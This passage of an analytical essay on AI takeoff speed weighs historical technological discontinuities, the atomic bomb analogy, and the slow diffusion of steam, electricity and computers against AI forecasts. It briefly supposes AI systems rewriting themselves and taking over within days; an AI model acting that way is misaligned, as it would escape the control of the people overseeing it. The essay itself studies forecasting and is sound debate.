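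The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, travelled at roughly 10,000 knots. It cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted a jump of this kind by watching the speed of rockets, which was rising much faster than the speed of aircraft, though someone watching only the Atlantic record would have had no warning.

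These cases support both sides of the 2021 dispute. Gradualists can say that the underlying technology improved step by step and a careful observer could have followed it. Yudkowsky can say that people living across the ocean still faced a sudden change. Which description matters more for AI depends on whether its uses have thresholds of this kind. For example, a company might gain little from a system that makes too many mistakes to work without supervision, but a lot from one that makes slightly fewer.

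### What counts as progress?

Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, or about six words an hour. At that rate, a 1,400-word message would have taken more than nine days, about as long as a ship. The cable was therefore a great advance only for short messages.

AI Impacts found that the telegraph produced a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. It also multiplied the amount of information a line can carry by the distance it covers, and found that this measure rose across all telecommunications from 1840 to 2015 with no discontinuity as large as ten years. People can therefore call the telegraph sudden or gradual, depending on which measure they choose.

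The right choice depends on what people wanted to send. A merchant who needed one price from London would have cared about the short message, while a newspaper that wanted a full parliamentary speech would have cared about the long one. So we can't infer how much impact the cable had from the size of the jump, even if we ignore that the cable soon broke.

### A less selective list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for discontinuities. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He rated the discontinuity as big for 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 per cent.

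Sempere's broader sample is less precise, because he mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgement, without requiring a measured trend. *Added techprior database* (Sempere 2020) counts aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". That may be true of the brothers, but it is a different kind of claim from a measured 351 years of progress in speed. Sempere also warned that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many.

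Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to about 10. A researcher from AI Impacts thought even this might be too high, and said the group's own figure of 32 per cent was not a base rate. The group had started with suggested technologies and dropped weak candidates after a quick look before calculating anything, so the 32 per cent is the share of strong candidates that passed the final steps. Eight of Sempere's technologies had been through that process, and three of them had turned out to have discontinuities.

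Sempere put the chance of a large and robust discontinuity in AI much higher, at about 30 per cent, partly because GPT-3 might have been one for language models. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way and might change it a lot after more thought.

Shah accepted 24 per cent as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he gave several reasons for a much lower figure for AI:

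- The jump would have to come at a particular point, as AI reached roughly human level. If a field has a 24 per cent chance of one big jump, and the jump is equally likely to fall in any tenth of its progress, the chance for a given tenth is 2.4 per cent. (The division into tenths is only an illustration.)
- Researchers had been working on AI for 60 years, with a great deal of effort by 2021, so they had probably found most of the easy breakthroughs. This is close to Christiano's argument from competition.
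- Nobody could name anything that looked likely to cause the jump. Shah thought people could have foreseen many of the jumps that came from new physics, such as spaceflight, though he wondered whether this was hindsight.
- The jump under discussion was far bigger than most of those on Sempere's list. It was comparable to the alien's bomb destroying the Earth on its first use.

Together, these reasons would have put his estimate far below 5 per cent if he had ignored the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken. He thought smaller jumps were more likely, such as a takeoff that counts as fast on Christiano's test.

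Shah also reviewed Sempere's big discontinuities. He agreed that the Wright brothers had gone from no flight to flight, but said this had little effect on anything people cared about at the time. Petroleum use may have jumped after 1850, but people often adopt a better product quickly, so he asked whether their ability to heat a home or travel a long distance had jumped too. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind later made modern chips possible, but at first it was slower and less reliable than its rival. Another participant added that the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown at almost the same rate before and after this type was invented in 1959. Shah did accept some items on the list, including printing and probably rockets, but said he knew little about many of the others.

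Most of the jumps he dismissed in his corrections were real changes in a technology's features, but not in what he thought people valued about it.

### Can anyone always find a smooth curve?

One critic of Sempere's post pointed out a danger in dismissing jumps this way. The critic argued that anyone with enough archives, hindsight and variables can show that a development was continuous, which makes the distinction almost useless for thinking about AI. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, but few people experienced the pandemic as gradual. The critic proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the other groups who had to respond to it. European shipbuilders may have improved their ships gradually, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs, who had not seen the earlier models.

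Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth curves. He counted radar as a big discontinuity because progress was so fast, even though engineers built several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. The improvements made German submarines much less effective. He added that if he had explained away some real jumps, 24 per cent would be too low. His reply answers the objection to his count but leaves open which measure to use.

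A critic raised a similar objection to Korzekwa's patterns, saying that no future could contradict them. If AI systems rewrote themselves and took over within days, a later writer could plot every intermediate version and say that each was only a modest improvement on the last. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not claiming a law. He thought exceptions could be explained, and that one of them, the first atomic bomb, should make people more worried about AI.

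The critic's example is a good reason to name the measure and the period in advance. Christiano's test does this by checking whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Someone who predicts only that AI progress will be "continuous" can choose the measure afterwards.

### Years are a poor unit for a fast field

AI Impacts included two trends from AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point in 2008, only four years ahead of trend, stands out. In image recognition, AlexNet was also only a few years ahead of trend, though the trend before it covered just two years.

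This is weaker evidence for gradual change than it seems, because a jump of a given size equals fewer years of progress when earlier progress was fast. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant imagined a secret US AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It might have cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. But developers had been increasing the computing power behind their largest systems so quickly that this spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, which AI Impacts would not have counted even as a moderate discontinuity.

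The same arithmetic applies to any measure that grows exponentially. If an ability doubles every year, a system ten years ahead of trend is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as good as expected, and one that is 100 times as good is less than seven years ahead. If an ability doubles every fifty years, a system only 15 per cent better than expected is ten years ahead.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) used AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. He tentatively put the chance of one around human-level AI at about 6 per cent, though he said this was not the main focus of his research. Even with no discontinuity, he gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would take less than a year to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's intellectual work to all of it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than five years.

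## What does the atomic bomb show?

Of the ten jumps that AI Impacts considered both large and robust, the one in the power of explosives best suits Bensinger's argument. People could work out roughly how powerful an atomic bomb would be from nuclear physics, but not from the history of explosives alone. The bomb is therefore a good test of how much of a technology's impact people can forecast from how it works.

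### A jump that nobody could see in the trend

In a chemical explosion, atoms change partners but their nuclei stay the same. In a nuclear explosion the nuclei themselves change, and the forces that hold them together are far stronger. Physicists can calculate the energy from the mass that disappears:

*E = Δm × c²*

Here *Δm* is the lost mass and *c* is the speed of light. A uranium nucleus loses about a thousandth of its mass when it splits, while TNT loses about one part in twenty billion when it explodes. Kilogram for kilogram, uranium can therefore release about twenty million times as much energy, a gap chemists could never have closed by improving TNT.

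Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. By Grace's figures, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, doubling about every five hundred years. Someone extending that trend from 1940 would have expected an improvement of less than 1 per cent by 1945. The first atomic bombs rated about 4,500. At the old pace, reaching that rating would have taken eleven more doublings, or more than 5,000 years.

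AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* bases its figure of about 7,000 years on fuller data, and other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. The rating slightly understates the atomic bomb, because it counts the weight of the whole device but only the filling of an ordinary bomb. By 1960 the best rating had reached 5 million (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

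Physicists had known since 1903 roughly how much more energy radioactive change releases than chemical change. That year Ernest Rutherford and a colleague estimated the energy of each particle that radium gives off, multiplied it by the number of atoms in a gram, and got at least 100 million calories. Hydrogen and oxygen release about 4,000 calories when they form a gram of water, the most per gram of any chemical change known at the time. Radioactive change therefore released at least 20,000 times as much energy per gram as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. They saw no reason to think that only radioactive elements contained this much energy.

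The Sun was another hint, since it had shone for far longer than any chemical fuel could last. But the Sun gives off thousands of times less heat per kilogram than a human body, so nobody could have inferred from it that nuclear energy could be released almost instantly. Bensinger's use of humans as evidence about AGI has the same limit.

### What physicists forecast

Rutherford knew how much energy the atom held, but he saw no way to get it out. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* of a talk he gave that September, he warned those who looked for sources of power in the atom that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". By another account, he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available, in which case he was right.

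The physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in a newspaper and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more neutrons. He didn't know of an element that would sustain one. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. A forecaster in 1933 who reasoned from mechanism could have known how big the jump would be if it came, but would have had no good way to tell whether it would come in ten years, in a hundred, or never.

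By 1940 physicists could say much more. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government what a uranium bomb would do. They expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, and thought the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. Radioactive material would kill anyone who entered the area, even days later, and the wind might carry enough of it to kill people several miles away. They admitted that nobody had built such a bomb, but said their conclusions rested mostly on well-established facts.

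As Reed (2025) points out in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the forecast of a ruined city centre came true at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He calls the energy estimate very conservative, and the real bombs were 15 to 20 times as powerful as forecast. But a typical bomb of the period weighed 500 pounds, so Frisch and Peierls were forecasting a weapon at least 4,000 times as powerful as the usual one. A 20-fold error is small by comparison, and nobody could have come nearly as close by studying dynamite.

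### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The listener in Bensinger's story of 1800 could not find out whether the alien's bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, faced the same question and could calculate an answer. They worried that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. To check, they compared how fast such a reaction would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. They found that the air would lose energy too fast for the reaction to spread, even on assumptions that made it easier to start than anyone thought likely.

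The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in an article first published in 1946 that such calculations needed only existing nuclear theory and well-explored phenomena (Bethe, 2020). This is why they deserved more trust than Rutherford's remark about moonshine. Later physicists calculated that the oceans could burn only if the water contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

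The calculation gave a firm answer but no probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the danger "fairly definitively refuted". However, the report that refuted it mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way, and recommended further work. An interviewer later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

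A probability would have had to include the chance that the physicists had overlooked something. They did overlook something in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb to yield at most 6 megatons and it yielded 15. As a result, radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away. To estimate how often such calculations go wrong, somebody has to count the errors in past ones, which means using a reference class. So even a forecaster who reasons entirely from physics needs a base rate to decide how far to trust her calculations. She can still ignore data on other technologies, such as the sizes of boats, because the relevant class is past calculations in physics.

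### Cost and casualties

Energy per kilogram is only one way to measure progress in explosives. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that energy per dollar may be a better measure if the aim is to explode things cheaply rather than lightly. AI Impacts found no clear jump on that measure. Its estimates, in roughly 2014 dollars, are:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
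|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average with development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | about $400 |

The average spreads the whole project's $20 billion cost over nine bombs, each equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. On either figure, the first atomic bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive power. The later weapons look far cheaper, though some may have been refurbished old ones.

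AI Impacts calls this evidence weak. The estimate for the cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot about to take off told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for ordinary explosives include only the filling. AI Impacts also had no earlier price trend to compare against, so it couldn't measure a discontinuity in cost.

Cost per ton also leaves out the aircraft and crews. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped nearly 1,700 tons of bombs on Tokyo, or about six tons each. At that rate, 20,000 tons of explosive would have filled more than 3,000 bombers. One aircraft could carry an atomic bomb of the same power, so the bomb's lower weight mattered a great deal to an air force, even if the explosion was no cheaper per ton.

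Most of the bombs dropped on Tokyo that night were incendiaries, and most of the energy that killed people came from their own burning houses. Most estimates of the dead are between 80,000 and 100,000. Estimates for Hiroshima range from about 70,000 to 140,000 deaths by the end of 1945. The two attacks therefore killed people on a similar scale, although an atomic bomb released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier bomb.

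If impact is the difference from what would otherwise have happened, the comparison with Tokyo matters more than the comparison with TNT. By August 1945, American bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities. If the atomic bomb had failed, they could have burned Hiroshima too. The bomb's impact in lives lost that month was therefore much smaller than its power would suggest. But firebombing needed hundreds of aircraft, weak air defences and a city that would burn, while an atomic attack needed only one bomber to get through. This made more difference in later wars than in 1945, when the United States had plenty of bombers and Japan could no longer stop them.

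### Surrender and deterrence

The bomb might still have had an enormous impact in 1945 if it ended the war. The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and attacked the next day, a few hours before the Americans bombed Nagasaki. The emperor decided that night to accept defeat. Because the shocks came so close together, historians can't easily separate their effects.

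The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about the surrender. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms, and the attack ended that hope. Critics such as Richard Frank and Sadao Asada give the bomb more weight, arguing that it shocked the emperor into acting and let the army surrender without admitting that it had been outfought. Each side can point to the emperor's words. He mentioned a cruel new bomb when he announced the surrender to the public, but when he addressed his soldiers two days later, he mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb.

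Both sides of this dispute agree on the bomb's yield, but they disagree about what persuaded a handful of men in Tokyo to surrender and what those men would have done without the bomb. If Hasegawa is right, the bomb might have shortened the war by only a few days. If his critics are right, it might have shortened it by months. A physicist in 1940 could not have worked out the answer in advance, and historians still disagree about it even with access to the archives.

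A country also needed many bombs, and the means to deliver them, before it could threaten to destroy another. The United States had only four bombs left after its 1946 tests, and it never found a way to dictate terms to Moscow before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates mutual deterrence between the great powers to the late 1950s, more than ten years after Hiroshima. The strategic effects of the sudden jump in explosive power built up gradually, through a series of advances in bomb production, aircraft and missiles.

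Deterrence also requires each side to believe that the other's weapons would survive a first strike, as Pimpale explains. A bomb hidden in a submarine deters an enemy better than an identical bomb on an unprotected airfield. He argues that a large lead in AI could one day let a country disarm its rivals without suffering retaliation. That would change the impact of the existing weapons without any change to the weapons themselves.

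Frisch and Peierls did foresee some of this. They said they didn't feel competent to discuss strategy, but argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use another. Reed sees this as an early statement of mutual deterrence. They also thought Britain might not want to use a weapon that was bound to kill large numbers of civilians. They reached both ideas by thinking about what governments want, and used physics only to estimate the size of the threat. But Germany never built a bomb, and the United States dropped two on cities in Japan, which had none.

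No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist trained as a scientist who knew what the weapons could do, said that nuclear war was almost certain within ten years unless the powers cut back their weapons. Deterrence partly explains why he was wrong, but the United States also did not use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where its enemies had none, though their Soviet ally did. Some scholars think that leaders came to see using the bomb as morally unthinkable, and others think that the world has been lucky, but none of these explanations follows from the bomb's physical properties.

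### Why was the first bomb usable?

The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception to the pattern of poor first versions, and he attributes this to the circumstances of the project. The builders were in a hurry, worked in secret and had very little of the material they needed, so they couldn't spare any for a crude device that only demonstrated the principle. He thinks that without those limits they would probably have built at least one device that was useless as a weapon.

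A critic strongly disagreed, arguing that the physics of a nuclear explosion rules out a feeble first version and that designers later had to work hard to make nuclear weapons weak enough to compare with the largest conventional ones. Korzekwa replied that he had meant a device too big and heavy to be useful, not necessarily a weak one. The critic answered that the Hiroshima bomb was exactly that kind of crude, heavy prototype, and it was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa agreed that this was a fair point, but added that the bomb had used about a billion dollars' worth of material, which was a strong reason not to proceed by trial and error.

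His best evidence is the laser, which he says had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources as the atomic bomb had over TNT. He also says the first useful laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb. But the very first laser wasn't much use, because its builders could experiment cheaply and didn't need a practical device on the first attempt. So a large physical advantage isn't enough to make the first version of a technology useful.

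The critic seems right that any working atomic bomb would have been immensely powerful, and Korzekwa seems right that it took a special effort to make one that an aircraft could carry to a target. On his account, a forecaster of AI should ask whether it is practical for developers to build and release poor versions. So far it has been, and they have released many.

The critic also wrote that anyone who wanted to know early in the twentieth century how much nuclear weapons would matter should have studied measurements of atomic masses rather than the progress of explosives. That is good advice for predicting the bomb's power, since the formula *E = Δm × c²* converts differences between those masses into energy. For AI, the critic suggested looking at the least energy that physics allows for a step of computation. But a forecaster can only use this limit to calculate the most computing that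 a given amount of electricity could power. She has no formula that converts computing into the ability to run a company or discover a drug, so she can't calculate an AI system's "yield" in the same way.

### The jump in weapons and the jump in a pile

Yudkowsky has often used nuclear physics as an analogy for AI. Grace points out that his analogy is about what happens inside a single nuclear pile, the early name for a reactor, rather than the leap from TNT to the bomb. As people add uranium to a pile, little happens until it reaches a critical mass. After that, the reaction grows far faster than anyone could add uranium. Similarly, AI systems might improve slowly until they are good enough to improve themselves, and then improve much faster than people could have improved them.

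A little arithmetic shows why a pile behaves this way. Suppose that each nucleus that splits causes an average of *k* others to split. If *k* is less than 1, a single split leads to a limited total:

*total splits = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)*

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, the sum has no limit and the reaction grows until something stops it. A small change in the pile can therefore greatly change the result, but only when *k* is near 1.

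Grace argues that this has little to do with the jump in explosive power, because older explosives also used chain reactions, though chemical ones. She attributes the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no energy source in between, and sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI.

She also considers whether the need for a critical mass explains why nobody built weak atomic bombs first. She rejects this explanation because nobody knew that concentrating uranium was important until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those seven years, each year's progress would have equaled about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The need for a critical mass can therefore explain only a tiny part of the jump.

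In her later survey, Grace lists three other features of the bomb that might help to explain it. The bomb used a newly discovered physical phenomenon. It received a sudden investment of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. And by the time scientists realised it was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, so there was no long period of small attempts. The last feature fits AI badly, because researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s and investors have raised their spending in many steps.

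Grace warns against concluding that AI will probably arrive abruptly from a vague memory that AI is like nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly. The first claim is about nuclear piles, and the second is about the history of weapons. Yudkowsky's analogy could still be correct, but we would need separate evidence that AI research has something like *k* and that this number can rise above 1. The physicists who built the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, didn't have to rely on an analogy, because they counted neutrons as they added each layer and used the rising count to predict when the pile would become critical.

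## Why did steam, electricity and computers take decades to matter, and will AI?

An atomic bomb can destroy a city whose people have never heard of it. Most other technologies change the world only after many people use them and rearrange their work around them, a process called diffusion. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but American factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s. Some forecasters expect AI to take as long. Whether they are right depends on what caused the delay and whether the same cause will slow AI.

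### How electricity changed the factory

In an American factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

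Factory owners at first used electric motors only to replace the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now get its power by wire from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

In the 1890s engineers began to sort machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A factory could then switch off any group it didn't need, and it typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel for power made up about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so saving a quarter of the coal cut total costs by at most about 0.75 per cent.

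The large gains came when owners put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts. The separate motors often required five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group. But owners could now arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. With no shafts hanging from the roof, it could be lighter, and cranes could move overhead. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

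### Why did owners wait?

By 1901, engineers knew what the new arrangement could do. Yet electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and just over half in 1919. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), made this delay famous by comparing it with the slow payoff from computers.

One reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $10 to run for each item it makes, and a new electric one would cost $8, plus $3 an item for the building. The owner of the old factory has already paid for his building, so he compares $10 with $11 and keeps the old factory. A newcomer would have to pay for a building of either kind. If both kinds cost $3 an item, she compares $13 with $11 and builds the electric one. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary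 of David's article, the best electric factories did appear first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Other industries followed as their old buildings wore out.

The delay in this example depends on the size of the advantage. If the new factory cost only $5 an item to run, its full cost would be $8 an item, and the owner would do better to abandon his old factory at once. Electricity was good enough for owners who were building a new factory anyway, but often not good enough to justify scrapping an existing one.

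Architects and electrical engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, one site at a time. Their rivals could copy what they learned, so nobody earned the full reward for experimenting. Electricity was also expensive until large regional utilities cut their prices after about 1914. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute these cuts partly to political changes that freed the utilities from regulation by town governments.

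In the meantime, owners who added motors to their old shafts and engines had more capital but not much more output. Partly for this reason, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, according to Devine's figures. It then rose by about half in ten years.

David and Wright describe a sharp break in manufacturing productivity after the First World War. Over the previous three decades or so, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

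But they attribute only part of the acceleration to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and within a decade the hourly wage of industrial workers rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited factories where one careless worker could disrupt the whole flow of materials. The summary of David's article links only about half of the acceleration to electric motors. A forecaster who uses the figure of 40 years from electricity is therefore relying on a number that depended partly on when a war and new immigration laws happened.

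### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer, as Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, shows with a method called growth accounting. In simplified form, it estimates how much a kind of equipment adds to growth in output per worker:

*contribution = equipment's share of national income × growth in equipment per worker + savings as the equipment gets cheaper to use*

A new technology can spread fast and still add almost nothing to growth, because its share of national income starts small. Between 1760 and 1800, British steam power per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.1 per cent of national income. The first part of the formula gives 0.004 percentage points of growth a year. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power grew a little more slowly, but the engines' share was 2.2 per cent, so the same calculation gives about 0.09 points.

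The table adds in the savings and, for steam, the railways. The American figures cover computers, software and communications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing in the United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
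| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam made its largest contribution about a century after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Steam took this long mainly because early engines were poor, whereas owners of electric motors had to wait for better factories. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power was often cheaper. Costs fell quickly only after engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, and by 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year.

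The figures for computers are harder to interpret. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David advised patience. He pointed out that people in 1990 were about as far from the first microprocessors as people in 1900 had been from the first light bulbs, when electricity had not yet raised productivity much. American productivity growth picked up after 1995, which seemed to prove him right.

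In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts draws a different conclusion from the same history. He suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner. Computers were already adding 0.68 points a year before 1990, far more than steam ever did. Some of the difference arises because American statisticians measure falls in computer prices generously, but correcting for this would remove less than 0.2 points. If Crafts is right, computers mattered early by historical standards.

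### What the three technologies have in common

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. The standard account, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, lists three features: many industries use the technology, it has a lot of room to improve, and its improvement makes invention in other industries more productive. Better motors, for example, made redesigning factories more worthwhile, and the redesigned factories needed more motors.

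The third feature explains why the benefits come late. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a new general-purpose technology leads people to invest in the things that complement it. While they do so, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth speeds up only when enough of these complements are in place.

This is a regularity of the kind Bensinger doubted, because it concerns the effects of technologies that work in different ways. It also has a known cause, so a forecaster can check whether that cause applies to AI, but she can't reliably predict how long the delay will be. Crafts estimates that the largest gains came about 80 years after Watt's engine and 40 years after the first power stations. The acceleration of the 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Steam was delayed mostly by bad engines and electricity mostly by old buildings, so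 the shrinking delays don't reliably predict a shorter wait for AI.

Some longer lists of general-purpose technologies include the water wheel, the laser and the factory system. David and Wright worry that the concept is being applied too broadly, since history may not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. A forecaster who wants a larger sample has to include technologies that fit the concept less well.

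### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow the same course in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while remaining under human control.

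Forecasters often fail to distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In a hospital, a language model might be the invention and a program that drafts patients' notes the innovation. The hospital adopts the program by buying it, but the program may save little money until managers change who writes the notes, who checks them and who is liable for a mistake.

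Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each step has its own speed limit, so even arbitrarily fast progress in methods need not produce a sudden jump in impact.

Their first evidence comes from decisions where mistakes do serious harm. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason for this caution is that complicated models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide.

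Learning by experience is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more places and collect more data, but it took over two decades because they couldn't let a car learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in any field where progress requires experiments on people. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so developers may also have to repeat this learning in each industry or even each firm.

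"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the usual figures exaggerate adoption even in ordinary office work. In an August 2024 survey, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. That is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers.

### "Profoundly abnormal"

Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that the historical limits no longer apply. They also dispute the claim about diffusion directly.

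Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. They attribute this speed to AI's generality and its similarity to people, which lets a lawyer who knows how to consult a paralegal consult a chatbot with little training.

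The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt both points. General Electric was running its own plant with 43 motors by 1892, but in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for the country's factory machinery. Other firms don't necessarily follow a bold adopter. A doctor who types a treatment plan into a chatbot has done something similar to the factory owner who attached a motor to his old shaft. Both changes are easy because everything around them stays the same, which may also be why they yield so little at first.

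How much the boldest users matter depends on which impact we want to forecast. National output is a sum over millions of firms, so a few enthusiasts barely change it. But a single user, such as a military that gives an unreliable system control of weapons, might be enough to cause a disaster. Alexander and his colleagues care mostly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so on that subject the two sides are partly addressing different questions.

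AI companies are the most important of the three for Alexander's argument. They are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so they encounter almost none of the usual obstacles to diffusion. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could develop systems that remove the obstacles elsewhere. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but Alexander and his colleagues point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. Development was slow because the software needs far more practice than a person does, and they see no reason why future AI should have this weakness.

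In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with the personal computer, which was expensive. She thinks search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years, are closer matches. She also argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not about AI. AI might take decades to spread and still be unlike anything before it, because it can do some of the thinking that earlier technologies only helped people do.

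Her best example is chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted contests in which a person and a computer played as a team, and argued for years that such teams were better than any computer alone. By around 2013, on her account, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but consider chess a special case because speed of calculation matters unusually much. She answers that AI has overtaken people at predicting the shapes of proteins and is producing new results in theorem proving, and that neither depends on speed in that way.

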